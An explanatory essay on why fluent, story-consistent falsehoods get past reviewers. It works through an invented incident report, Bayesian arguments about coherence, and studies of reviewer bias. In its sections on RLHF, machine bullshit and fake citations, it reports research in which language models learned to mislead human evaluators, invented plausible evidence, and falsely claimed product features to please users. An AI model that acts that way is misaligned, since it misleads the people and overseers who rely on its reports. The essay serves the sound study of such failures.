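# Why fluent, story-consistent falsehoods get past human and automated reviewers

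## What reviewers are asked to catch

Reviewers decide whether a text is correct. Editors, auditors, judges and senior engineers have long done this work, and a growing share of what they review now comes from language models, which write fluently whether or not their facts are right. Automated reviewers are language models that do the same job. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied why reviewers catch some false statements and miss others. Many people suspect that a falsehood is harder to catch when it reads well and fits the account around it.

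Suppose that an online service fails one night, and that a language model drafts the incident report, the short account that engineers keep of what went wrong and why:

> The team released a new configuration at 02:10. Errors rose from 02:12. The change had halved a connection limit, so requests timed out. Reverting it at 02:40 restored service.

The report's one false statement is that the new configuration started the failure. The monitoring log shows errors rising from 02:02, eight minutes before the release. Perhaps lowering the limit on how many connections a server will hold open at once made an existing problem worse, which would explain why service came back after the revert. But an engineer who believes the report will correct the limit and leave the original fault in place.

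Suppose the draft had instead made the false claim that errors fell after the release. A reader could object without seeing the log, because the time-outs would make no sense and there would have been no reason to revert anything.

The example is invented, but language models do make mistakes like this. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models the alerts from simulated cloud failures, asked for the cause, and listed 16 recurring faults in the models' reasoning. These include "temporal misordering", where a model infers a cause that the order of events rules out, and fabricated evidence, where a model cites alerts or measurements that do not exist. The incident report above combines the two, since its invented time hides an impossible order of events. The models were weak by current standards, so their failure rates are a poor guide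 to newer systems. On the easier of two datasets, the best model had the right component and fault type among its first three guesses in only 36% of cases.

### Fluency, coherence and truth

Fluency is how easily readers take in and understand a text. If the time in "Errors rose from 02:12" is wrong, rewording the sentence as "An elevation in the incidence of error conditions was observable with effect from 02:12" makes it less fluent, but doesn't change how wrong the time is or how well it fits the rest of the report.

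Coherence is how well the parts of an account fit and explain one another, whether or not they are true. In the incident report, the release explains the halved limit, the halved limit explains the time-outs, and the recovery after the revert seems to confirm the whole chain. If the report included "Errors fell after the release", every sentence would still read easily, but the account would no longer be coherent.

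Truth depends on neither. It is a matter of what the servers did that night, and no amount of rereading will settle it.

Automatic scoring can also fail to separate these properties. Many studies of automated diagnosis grade a model's answer by how closely its wording or meaning resembles a reference answer, and Riddell and colleagues object that such scores can hide a partly wrong diagnosis. For example, if the true cause was a halved memory limit, an answer that gave a halved connection limit as the cause would share most of its words with the correct one.

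A story-consistent error, then, is a false statement that fits the account around it, and a clashing error is a false statement that conflicts with that account. Both terms describe a relation between a sentence and its surroundings. "Errors rose from 02:12" is story-consistent only because the report traces the failure to a release at 02:10. True statements can fit or clash too:

| | Fits the incident report | Clashes with it |
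|---|---|---|
| True | "The team released a new configuration at 02:10." | "Errors rose from 02:02." |
| False | "Errors rose from 02:12." | "Errors fell after the release." |

If someone corrected the time in the draft to 02:02 and changed nothing else, the correct time would look like a mistake. Checking whether details fit together is reasonable because true accounts are usually consistent, but a reviewer who relied on fit alone here would pass the false time and query the true one.

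### Hits and false alarms

Reviewers may flag true statements by mistake, so assessing them requires two measures. The hit rate is the share of false statements that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true statements that the reviewer flags.

Take a document with 100 statements, 10 of them false. A reviewer who flags 7 of the false ones and 9 of the 90 true ones has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Whoever receives the 16 flags has a short list to look into, and nearly half of it is real trouble. Another reviewer flags all 100 statements. That reviewer's hit rate is a perfect 100%, but so is the false-alarm rate, and the recipient knows nothing new about where the errors are. Flagging by coin toss is no better, with both rates at about 50%. Flags carry information only when the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate. (Separating a reviewer's sensitivity,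 the ability to tell true from false, from the threshold for raising a flag takes a little more arithmetic, which belongs with the measurement of misses.)

When errors are rare, even a tiny false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. Maxim Topaz, a health researcher at Columbia University, led a screening of about 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to works that do not exist. In an interview with 林 (2026), published in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz called false alarms the project's hardest technical problem, because there were more than 97 million references to check. If the system had wrongly flagged one genuine reference in a thousand, it would have produced about 97,000 false alarms. The highest fabrication rate the team found, in early 2026, was 56.9 invented references per 10,000 papers. Even at that rate, the whole collection would have contained only about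 14,000 invented references, and false alarms would have outnumbered them by nearly seven to one.

### The question, stated exactly

Do reviewers flag errors that fit the story less often than errors that clash with it, when the two are equal in severity, subject and difficulty? Two errors are equally severe if believing either would do the same harm, and equally difficult if checking either would take the same skill and effort. False-alarm rates also need to be measured, because a reviewer who queries everything odd will catch many clashing errors but also query many odd truths.

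The two false statements about the incident are not a fair pair by this standard because they differ in severity, even though they concern the same subject and a reviewer could refute both with the same log. An engineer who believes that errors fell after the release will still be right to look elsewhere for the cause.

A better test keeps the false sentence and changes the text around it. Two copies of the report say "Errors rose from 02:12", and the same log entry refutes this in both. One copy also says "The on-call engineer received an alert about rising errors at 02:05", so the false sentence clashes with that copy and fits the other. If reviewers flag the false sentence less often where it fits, the fit caused the difference.

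A reviewer who has only the text can catch the false time in the second copy by comparing 02:12 with 02:05, but the first copy has no such inconsistency. Reviewers working from the text alone will therefore almost certainly catch the error more often in the second copy, and this difference needs no psychological explanation. The more interesting claim is that good fit with the story lowers the hit rate even among reviewers who already know the right time or have the log open beside them.

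Three other explanations compete with that claim.

Reviewers may miss a false statement because they lack the knowledge to see that it is wrong. If that is the only reason, they should catch it once they have the facts.

Reviewers may miss story-consistent falsehoods because they lack time. They can notice a contradiction just by reading, but finding the right log takes minutes, so a hurried reviewer will catch contradictions and little else. If so, the gap between catching contradictions and catching consistent falsehoods should shrink as deadlines loosen. Low motivation has much the same effect. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* cites a March 2026 paper which found that service workers skipped checking AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

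Reviewers may instead miss falsehoods because they trust the source. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an experiment in which participants sorted images into civilians and enemy combatants, then received random feedback from a robot. Their first judgements were mostly accurate, yet they reversed them in most cases where the robot disagreed. The random verdicts came with no story, so trust can mislead people even without a coherent story. If trust explains the misses, their number should vary with what reviewers believe about the writer.

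These explanations can operate together. Researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. Students who got the warning about summaries checked the summaries more often, but the warning about mathematics had no significant effect. Some participants said they had trusted the chatbot's mathematics from the start, and some said the time limit had cut into their checking. Ignorance, haste and trust all keep the reviewer from looking beyond the page. Each can therefore cause reviewers to miss more story-consistent errors than clashing ones, so an experiment has to rule out all three before attributing that gap to coherence.

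### Who does the reviewing

Many people now review AI output as part of another job. Lawyers check citations in briefs, developers read generated code, and clinicians correct notes drafted by AI scribes. According to Axios's article, obvious fabrications are easy to catch and convincing ones cause the trouble. This view is widely held, but the article gives no count of either kind.

Existing counts cover only errors that somebody eventually noticed, so nobody knows how many remain in court files and journals. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains a database of court cases involving AI errors. According to Scientific American, it lists more than 1,400 from the past three years, and the rate has settled at about 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. Academic journals have the same problem. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) recounts how the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary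 in July 2026, nine months after publishing it. Its authors had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to turn a list of database numbers into formatted references and had not checked the output. Most of the dozen or so references could not be traced in public databases.

A British police case, which came fully to light in 2026, shows several layers of review failing on one document. Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. On 16 October the city's safety advisory group, which advises on public events, accepted a recommendation from West Midlands Police that no away fans should attend. After heavy public criticism the group met again on 24 October, and the police gave it a written report on the risks. The report cited a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United on 9 November 2023, naming the competition and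 round, but that match never took place. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, reports in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that an interviewee inside the force said the claim came from a Copilot search.

The group had decided on the ban eight days earlier, so the invented match did not cause it. But the group's chair had promised to rely on the report for a completely fresh look at the decision, and the report contained other errors. It described Maccabi fans in Amsterdam, a year earlier, "throwing innocent members of the public into the river". Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors of one person in a canal, a Maccabi supporter thrown in by an apparently pro-Palestinian group. The report put the Dutch deployment at 5,000 officers, but the Dutch commanders gave the figure as 1,200. Most of the mistakes Cooke lists made the visiting fans look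 more dangerous, which supported the force's recommendation. Cooke concluded that the force's assessment had been shaped by confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and favouring information that supports what you already believe.

Time was short, and part of the material never went through the force's own intelligence unit. Trust also played a part. In *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), Parliament's Home Affairs Committee supposes that the advisory group did not want to second-guess a partner organisation, although events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. Lack of knowledge explains less, because the elected commissioner who oversees the force told the committee that he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence, yet in the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch inspectorate's report that contradicted it. In the committee's view, he put defending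 the chief constable ahead of holding him to account, which is again closer to trust than to any effect of the story. Since nobody recorded which errors the police had removed from earlier drafts, the case cannot show whether errors that clashed with the story would have been more likely to be caught.

In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating the conduct of the former chief constable and four others, including a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The investigation continues. The inspectorate's final report, published in September, recommends that chief constables quality-check any intelligence product made with AI, and that members of safety advisory groups treat all AI-generated material as needing human verification (Police Professional, *Government must review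 public safety at events, says inspectorate*, 2026).

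## Asking how the text was produced

Before reading the incident report, a reviewer can ask who wrote it and what information the writer had. The answers affect how much weight the report's coherence deserves. If several people separately give accounts that fit together, that is good evidence that they are right, but coherence in a report written entirely by one author may show only that the author can tell a consistent story.

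### Why agreement counts as evidence

Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, imagines three dubious witnesses to a robbery. One says John was at the scene, another says he has a gun, and the third says he moved a large sum into his bank account soon afterwards. Few people would convict John on any one witness's word, but together the three make a strong case.

Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how separate investigations can strengthen a claim. Suppose a reviewer starts with a probability of 0.1 that the 02:10 release caused the failure, or odds of 1 to 9. An engineer then investigates and blames the release. Engineers like this one blame a release 80% of the time when it is at fault and 20% of the time when it isn't, so this finding is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the odds by this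 factor of 4, called the likelihood ratio, gives 4 to 9, a probability of about 0.31. If a second engineer investigates separately and also blames the release, multiplying by 4 again gives odds of 16 to 9, a probability of 0.64.

Now suppose the second engineer merely read the first report and repeated it. The second report would be the same whether or not the release was at fault, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.31. Olsson credits the philosopher Alvin Goldman with showing this for witnesses who copy one another.

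Many real cases lie in between. If the second engineer copies half the time and investigates the other half, a second report blaming the release has a probability of 0.9 when the release is at fault and 0.6 when it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5.

| Evidence that the release caused the failure | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 9 | 0.10 |
| One report | 4 to 9 | 0.31 |
| Two reports, the second a copy | 4 to 9 | 0.31 |
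| Two reports, with an even chance that the second is a copy | 6 to 9 | 0.40 |
| Two independent reports | 16 to 9 | 0.64 |

Multiplying by 4 twice is valid only if the reports are conditionally independent, meaning that once you know whether the claim is true, learning of one report doesn't change the probability of the other. Reports from two engineers who have never spoken can still violate this condition. If both engineers read the same chart, and its clock runs ten minutes fast, both will put the first errors at 02:12 and blame the release.

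Agreement on a specific detail is more striking than agreement on a vague one. C. I. Lewis, the American philosopher whose 1946 book started much of this discussion, compared independent false witnesses to people drawing marbles from a very large collection that contains a single white one. There are so many possible false stories that the witnesses will hardly ever pick the same one by chance. So if two engineers working from separate records both name 02:02, it would be quite a coincidence for both to be wrong. But if one author invents the time 02:12 and repeats it in the summary and the timeline, the match involves no coincidence.

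Lewis saw that his argument fails when the witnesses confer. If their agreement still counted as evidence, he wrote, "unreliable reporters would be working in the interest of truth" whenever they coordinated their stories.

### Whether worthless reports can add up

Philosophers have disagreed about whether each report also needs some credibility of its own. Lewis thought it did. Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that independence was enough, because if enough witnesses agreed, the only remaining explanation would be that they were telling the truth.

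The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives a proof that supports Lewis. A report that is worthless by itself leaves the probability unchanged, so its likelihood ratio is 1. If the reports are conditionally independent, their ratios multiply to 1, so even a thousand of them would leave the reviewer's probability at 0.1.

Michael Huemer, who published an early version of the proof, later decided that it used the wrong definitions of independence and of a worthless report, and found others under which agreement could still help. Other philosophers reject the use of probability to settle the question. But conditional independence is the standard definition, and BonJour gradually moved away from his original position.

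The proof matters for reviewing because a language model can easily be like the worthless witness. Suppose a model receives the release notes but not the monitoring log. It will probably write that errors rose after the release whether they did or not. Its report on that point has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and more detail of the same kind won't make the report stronger evidence.

In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann build these conditions into their account of coherence, which they treat as the property of a set of statements that raises our confidence in its content, other things being equal, when the statements come from independent and partially reliable sources. In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, they argue that no ranking of sets of statements by coherence can guarantee that we have more reason to believe the more coherent set, even with everything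 else held equal. A reviewer therefore has no general scale on which more coherence always means more support, even when the sources meet these conditions. The connection is weaker still when the sources are not independent. Olsson remarks that a good novel can be highly coherent, "perhaps far more so than reality itself".

### One author, many sentences

One model wrote all the statements in the incident report, and it took the others into account when writing each one. The fact that they support one another is therefore much weaker evidence that they are true than it would be if separate people had supplied them.

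It could have written a different report just as easily:

> A nightly backup started at 02:00 and slowed the database. Errors rose from 02:02 as requests queued. The backup finished at 02:40, and service recovered.

This account is as coherent as the first, but they can't both be true. Philosophers call this problem the alternative systems objection. Any coherent set of beliefs may have equally coherent rivals that contradict it, so coherence alone is not enough to identify the true one.

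A text by a single author can still contain independent evidence. If the model had quoted the monitoring log, a message from the on-call engineer and a customer's complaint, a reviewer could count those as three sources after checking that the model had copied them correctly. But the author can still leave out records that contradict the text. Most of the errors in the West Midlands Police report made the visiting fans look more dangerous, and a reader who treated each error as a separate warning would have counted the force's own leaning several times.

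The wording of the request also matters. An engineer who already suspects the release might ask a chatbot to explain how it caused the failure. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) analyses exchanges like this, in which a user shares a hypothesis and the chatbot answers with examples that agree with it. A user who takes the examples for a fair sample of the world grows more confident with each one, although none carries new information. Even a perfectly rational user would make this mistake if they were wrong about how the chatbot picked its examples. In the terms used above, the engineer assigns a likelihood ratio of 4 to answers whose real ratio is 1.

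### Do false outputs read more like stories?

The argument so far depends only on an author being able to make false statements fit the rest of the text. Some researchers have also suggested that language models' false outputs are more coherent than their true ones.

In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) compared true and false responses in three dialogue datasets that researchers use to study hallucination, the tendency of language models to state things that are false or unsupported by their sources. They trained ELECTRA-large, a text-classification model, on Reddit posts that experts had marked as stories or not, then used it to score each response for narrativity, meaning how much it reads like a story. The score is the classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that a text is a story. It measures resemblance to Reddit storytelling, which is related to coherence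 but not the same.

False responses had the higher average score in all three collections. The last column of the table divides each gap by the typical spread of the scores (their standard deviation) to make the collections comparable.

| Collection | Who wrote the responses | False | True | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 | 0.56 |
| BEGIN | People and models of the GPT-2 era | 0.658 | 0.561 | 0.52 |
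| HaluEval | ChatGPT wrote the false ones | 0.655 | 0.638 | 0.11 |

The two larger gaps are moderate, and the HaluEval gap is tiny. HaluEval's median scores are 0.669 for false responses and 0.664 for true ones, and the most story-like quarter of the true responses starts at a higher score than the most story-like quarter of the false ones. A reviewer who flagged every HaluEval response scoring above 0.669 would catch half of the false responses and wrongly flag almost half of the true ones, which is barely better than chance. On FaithDial, a threshold that catches half of the false responses wrongly flags somewhat more than a quarter of the true ones.

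The study's widest gap came from FaithDial, where people wrote the responses, so it isn't direct evidence about language models. FaithDial also labels a response "hallucinated" if it goes beyond a supplied source text, and some of those responses may be true. Sui and colleagues counted responses that annotators had called generic or uncooperative as true. These bland replies are unlikely to read like stories, so they may account for part of the gap.

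The study's evidence on coherence is weak. Sui and colleagues scored the dialogues with an automatic measure of coherence and found that more story-like responses tended to score higher. The fit statistic was only 0.004, where 0 would mean that narrativity had no explanatory value, but with more than 65,000 responses even a pattern this weak is statistically significant. No human readers took part, so the study didn't test whether story-like falsehoods fool people. Sui and colleagues wanted to defend what they call confabulation as a potentially useful by-product of the ability to tell coherent stories.

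The newest outputs in the data came from ChatGPT in 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent work is *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026), which takes the term "confabulation" from Sui and colleagues and compares a model's account of a real person's past with that person's records. The model produced scenes that the records did not support for 96.7% of the days it wrote about. The audit doesn't compare how true and invented scenes read, so it is still unknown whether the falsehoods of current models are more story-like than their truths.

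### Does training on approval make errors more convincing?

A better reason to suspect that models produce convincing errors is how developers train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs or choose between them. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then adjust the first model so that its outputs score higher. Developers want correct answers, but the ratings record which answers people approve of. If raters miss an error because the answer sounds right, training will reward the model for sounding right, even when it is wrong.

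Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with human evaluators. In one task, a model based on Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a small coding model wrote Python programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge whether each program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests.

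The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF. For question answering, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's choices on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, and the other on human judgements on the same kind of question. The coding model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, a stand-in for the simple tests people tend to write.

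| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved their outputs more often. The last column shows the percentage of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, so their hit rate is 100% minus that figure. On the questions, the hit rate fell from 53–59% to 30–35%.

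Some of this may come from evaluators becoming more willing to approve any answer, right or wrong. About half of the answers were right, so under the general reward, a rise of 23.5 points in approved errors should by itself have added nearly 12 points to evaluators' overall error rate. The rate rose by only 7.4 points, which suggests that evaluators also rejected fewer right answers. The estimate is rough because Wen and colleagues calculated the last column only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Still, evaluators can catch fewer errors without becoming worse at telling true from false.

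The evaluators kept up their effort after RLHF, using the full three minutes as before and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the passages were about 5,000 tokens long, or several thousand words, which is more than most people can read in three minutes, so the evaluators had to rely on the model's arguments. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which evaluators easily caught. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. It still invented evidence, but the inventions were now relevant and plausible. In one case it made up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

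That is close to the difference between a clashing error and a story-consistent one. But Wen and colleagues made these observations by reading examples. The arguments also changed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall in the hit rate was due to consistency.

The programs suggest that less fluent text can also escape review if it leads the reviewer to use a weaker check. After RLHF, the incorrect programs were harder to read, with tangled control flow and fewer separate functions. Evaluators gave up on following the logic and relied on a few tests of their own, which the programs passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the version from before RLHF passed 58.3%.

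### The dispute over the experiment

The human results are clear enough, but it is much less clear whether ordinary RLHF would produce such a misleading model. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the question-answering experiments and found two serious problems.

The training software cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that about 86% to 88% no longer contained enough to settle the questions. So the model being trained could do little but guess and then defend its guess. In reruns with the original code, it ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

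The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story, so it could not distinguish a true argument from a merely plausible one.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward with both problems fixed. They gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. With the full story, the model could earn its reward by answering correctly, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original setup, accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

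Their repair changed several things at once. In one further run, they kept the new model and prompts but brought back the shortened stories and the blind reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the original pattern, in which the reward rises while accuracy falls, did not return. This run doesn't support the critique's summary, which attributes that pattern entirely to the missing information. Evidently the choice of model or the prompts mattered too.

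They did not rerun the human study, so nobody knows how often evaluators would approve wrong answers from the repaired model. They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward, though they argue that the same faults affect it. They only inspected the programming experiment, in which the software cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and capped the length of the programs. This may have encouraged dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect.

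Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were part of the design. Real raters don't have time to check every answer against a long article, they said, so a reward model without the article imitates them. They added that truncation is common in training software, even if the largest laboratories can avoid it, and that they had never instructed the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper presents the setup as standard practice and mentions neither the truncation nor the missing article.

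The critics are right on that last point, since a reader of the paper would not have guessed that the reward model scored answers without the information needed to check them. But the reply makes a useful point. Training can improve only how an answer looks if the people or programs giving the reward cannot check the facts, whereas being right is often the easiest way to score well if they can. This fits Wen and colleagues' control experiment, in which training on actual correctness improved accuracy and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

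The critique also doesn't change the evaluators' judgements. Whatever made the arguments persuasive, people who had the passage beside them approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

### Evidence from later experiments

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in deployed products trained on feedback from users rather than paid annotators. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied small Llama models trained with RLHF for immediate user satisfaction. The models acted as shopping assistants for users who wanted to know whether a cheap product had a certain feature. The researchers controlled what information the assistant had.

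When the product had the feature, Llama-3-8b's answers included it 87.5% of the time before RLHF and 97.8% afterwards. When the model's information showed that the feature was missing, its answers stated that the product had it 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. When the model had no information about the feature, its answers stated that the product had it 20.9% of the time before RLHF and 84.5% afterwards.

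Before RLHF, the assistant was about 7.4 times as likely to say yes when the product had the feature as when it didn't. Afterwards, this likelihood ratio was only 1.4. A shopper who initially gave the feature a probability of 0.1 should have raised that to 0.45 after a yes from the original assistant, but only to 0.14 after a yes from the trained one. The researchers also used the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers to estimate what it internally treated as true. They concluded that training had left this mostly unchanged but had weakened its connection to what the model claimed. They did not measure whether shoppers believed the assistant.

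In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) studied fabricated references, which look as good as real ones to anybody who doesn't look them up. Naboulsi put 900 questions to twelve versions of openly available models. Some had only their initial training on raw text, and others had the further training that turns a model into an assistant, which often includes RLHF. The rate of fabrication was 4.8% without the further training and 56.7% with it. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the assistants but not in the raw models, and a control prompt that only asked for a longer answer had a smaller effect.

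Naboulsi then built a scorer that used only the surface features of citations, with no information about whether the works existed. It preferred the assistants' output 86% of the time, largely because that output cited more. A rater who counts references without opening them would also favor output with more citations. But Naboulsi had also predicted before collecting the data that fabrication would rise most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it didn't. Assistants may invent references just because they have learned to follow instructions, even an instruction to cite works they have no information about. To prove that the reward is responsible, researchers would have to change it during training and see whether fabrication changed too.

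All of these experiments used open models well behind the best systems of late 2026, so the rates don't apply to those systems. The mechanism might still apply, because it depends more on what the rater can check than on how capable the model is.

### What a reviewer may infer from a text's origin

A sentence isn't false just because a model wrote it. The same model wrote "The team released a new configuration at 02:10", which is true. A smooth, story-like style isn't a reliable sign of error either, because the gap that Sui and colleagues found is too small and too old to serve as a test.

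Knowing how a text was produced helps a reviewer decide how much weight to give agreement within it or between drafts. If one author wrote an account, its internal consistency should add very little to the probability that it is true, however many details agree. A second draft by the same model from the same notes is closer to a copy than to independent confirmation. A draft by a different model may be better evidence, but if both models used the same incomplete notes, both will lack the same information.

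Knowing how a text was produced also helps a reviewer see which statements the model could have had a source for. The request and the supplied material are easier to find out than what the model's training rewarded, which vendors seldom publish exactly and reviewers can do little about. Suppose the engineer who commissioned the incident report says that the model was given the release notes and the team's chat messages and asked to explain how the release had caused the failure. The release time and the halved limit probably come from the notes. But the model had no monitoring log, so it had no good source for when errors began to rise, and the request implied that this happened after the release at 02:10. The reviewer should check that time first.

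## Judging before and after seeing an AI's answer

The reviewer of the incident report has to find out when the errors began. A reviewer who first reads "Errors rose from 02:12" in the draft may scroll the monitoring log to 02:12, find plenty of errors there and accept the sentence. The log also shows errors ten minutes earlier, but the draft gave the reviewer no reason to scroll up. A reviewer who opens the log before reading the draft will look for the first error and find it at 02:02.

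### Bias and sensible deference

Accepting an AI's answer without much thought can be the right policy. Suppose an AI is right on 75% of a set of questions with two possible answers, and a reviewer's own guesses are right on 55%. A reviewer who accepts every answer will score 75%, and one who overrules the AI on a hunch will usually do worse. Sensible deference means giving an answer the weight that its source's record deserves. It can produce good accuracy, but a reviewer who always defers catches none of the AI's errors, which is a hit rate of zero.

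Automation bias is accepting a machine's output with too little checking, even when contrary information is available. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites Skitka and colleagues' argument that automated cues make people less likely to look for other evidence or to think hard about the evidence they have.

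Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. The chief inspector of constabulary blamed it for the West Midlands Police assessment, and it can affect even a reviewer who checks diligently. The favoured belief could just as well come from a colleague as from an AI.

A single accepted error could result from automation bias or confirmation bias. Researchers can detect automation bias by keeping an answer the same and changing whether a person or a machine is named as its author. They can detect confirmation bias by tracking a reviewer's confidence as evidence comes in. They also need to count the right answers that reviewers reject. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), who studied people judging tutors' praise with AI help, call this under-reliance and measure it separately from over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong suggestions.

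### Twenty minutes of research

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tracked confidence this way. They hired 106 UK freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. Experts had written or adapted the questions so that pasting them into a search engine would not reveal the answers.

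For each question, participants first used a slider to rate how probable each option was. Then they read an answer from GPT-4, with its reasoning, and moved the slider again. The researchers had told them that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Participants then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using other AI systems, and gave a final probability.

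About half of the participants also received research guidance, six questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. A separate group of ten people did the research without AI help.

| Approach | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Accepting every AI answer | 75% |
| AI answer, then research | 74% |
| AI answer and guidance, then research | 73% |
| Research without AI (ten people) | 73% |

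The difference between the two main groups was not statistically significant. Each participant researched for roughly 16 hours, but on average they did no better than if they had accepted every answer unread.

When the AI was wrong, participants gave its answer a higher probability after reading it, and raised that probability further after doing their research. The extended version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports the same pattern in a second wave of participants, who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer and could stop before or continue past 20 minutes. Low motivation is therefore unlikely to fully explain the pattern.

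Participants' notes suggest how it happened. Many mistook a failure to find evidence against the answer for support for it. One who became more confident in a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and felt that the AI must therefore be correct. Another understood little of the legal sources and sided with the AI because it was usually right, which was a fairly sensible reason to defer.

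### How much an empty search should count

Finding nothing wrong with an answer is some evidence that it is correct. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the search would have found a problem if there was one.

Suppose a participant initially gives the AI's answer a 0.75 probability of being right. The search will turn up an apparent contradiction half the time if the answer is wrong, and a tenth of the time if it is right. Finding no contradiction has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 divided by 0.5, or 1.8, which raises the probability to 0.84. Finding one has a ratio of 0.1 divided by 0.5, or 0.2, which lowers it to about 0.38. When the answer is wrong, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the participant's average confidence in wrong answers falls from 0.75 to 0.61.

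The same holds for other numbers. Somebody who weighs evidence correctly will sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer, but on average, research should make them less confident in it. If the search is too weak to help, their confidence should hardly change. For example, if a novice would find a contradiction in 12% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, finding none has a likelihood ratio of only 1.02 in favor of the answer being right.

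The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests that they gave supporting evidence too much weight. But the AI learned from much of the same text that participants searched, so the web may also mislead people on the twelve questions the AI got wrong. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare how people judge those questions after the same research with and without the AI's answer. The ten unassisted people are too few for that, and they were not randomly assigned. Confirmation bias is still the more likely explanation, given what participants wrote.

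The research may still have helped. By the end, the odds participants gave the AI's answer had grown by about twice as large a factor when it was right as when it was wrong. But some of that difference may come from clues in the answers themselves, which participants read before they began searching.

### Why the guidance didn't help

An example from the extended paper shows a flaw in some of the guidance. Participants had to choose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The translations differed only in that the first used *klaku* where the second used *krixa*. GPT-4 chose the first. Its top two suggestions were to look up those words, which a reviewer should do. But it also suggested checking the translation of "At the funeral, I" and of the phrase meaning "can only", which were the same in both options. Confirming those parts might feel reassuring,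 but it could not help participants choose between the translations.

A reviewer of the incident report could make the same mistake by confirming that the team released a configuration at 02:10 that halved a limit, and reverted it at 02:40. These facts are true, but they would also be true if the nightly backup had caused the failure.

For each of the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong, Recchia and colleagues asked an expert which of the six suggestions would help a non-expert reach the right answer. On average, the experts chose 39% of them, and only 55% of those GPT-4 marked as high priority. Participants with guidance moved towards wrong answers as much as those without it, but less towards right ones.

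The damage was clearest in the first wave, where the group with guidance scored significantly worse, 72% against 74%. In the second wave the scores were 75% and 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The second wave was smaller and had different instructions as well as the bonus, so the reason the disadvantage disappeared is unclear.

### Questioning the AI instead

Before this experiment, the researchers had let people question the AI. Each of 192 participants answered four questions on similar subjects and could chat with GPT-3.5 but not search the web. The model's own first answers, collected beforehand, were right on 75% of the questions. Participants who only chatted with it scored 69%, significantly worse than the model alone. Others first read the model's arguments for both options, a simple form of debate, and scored 73%.

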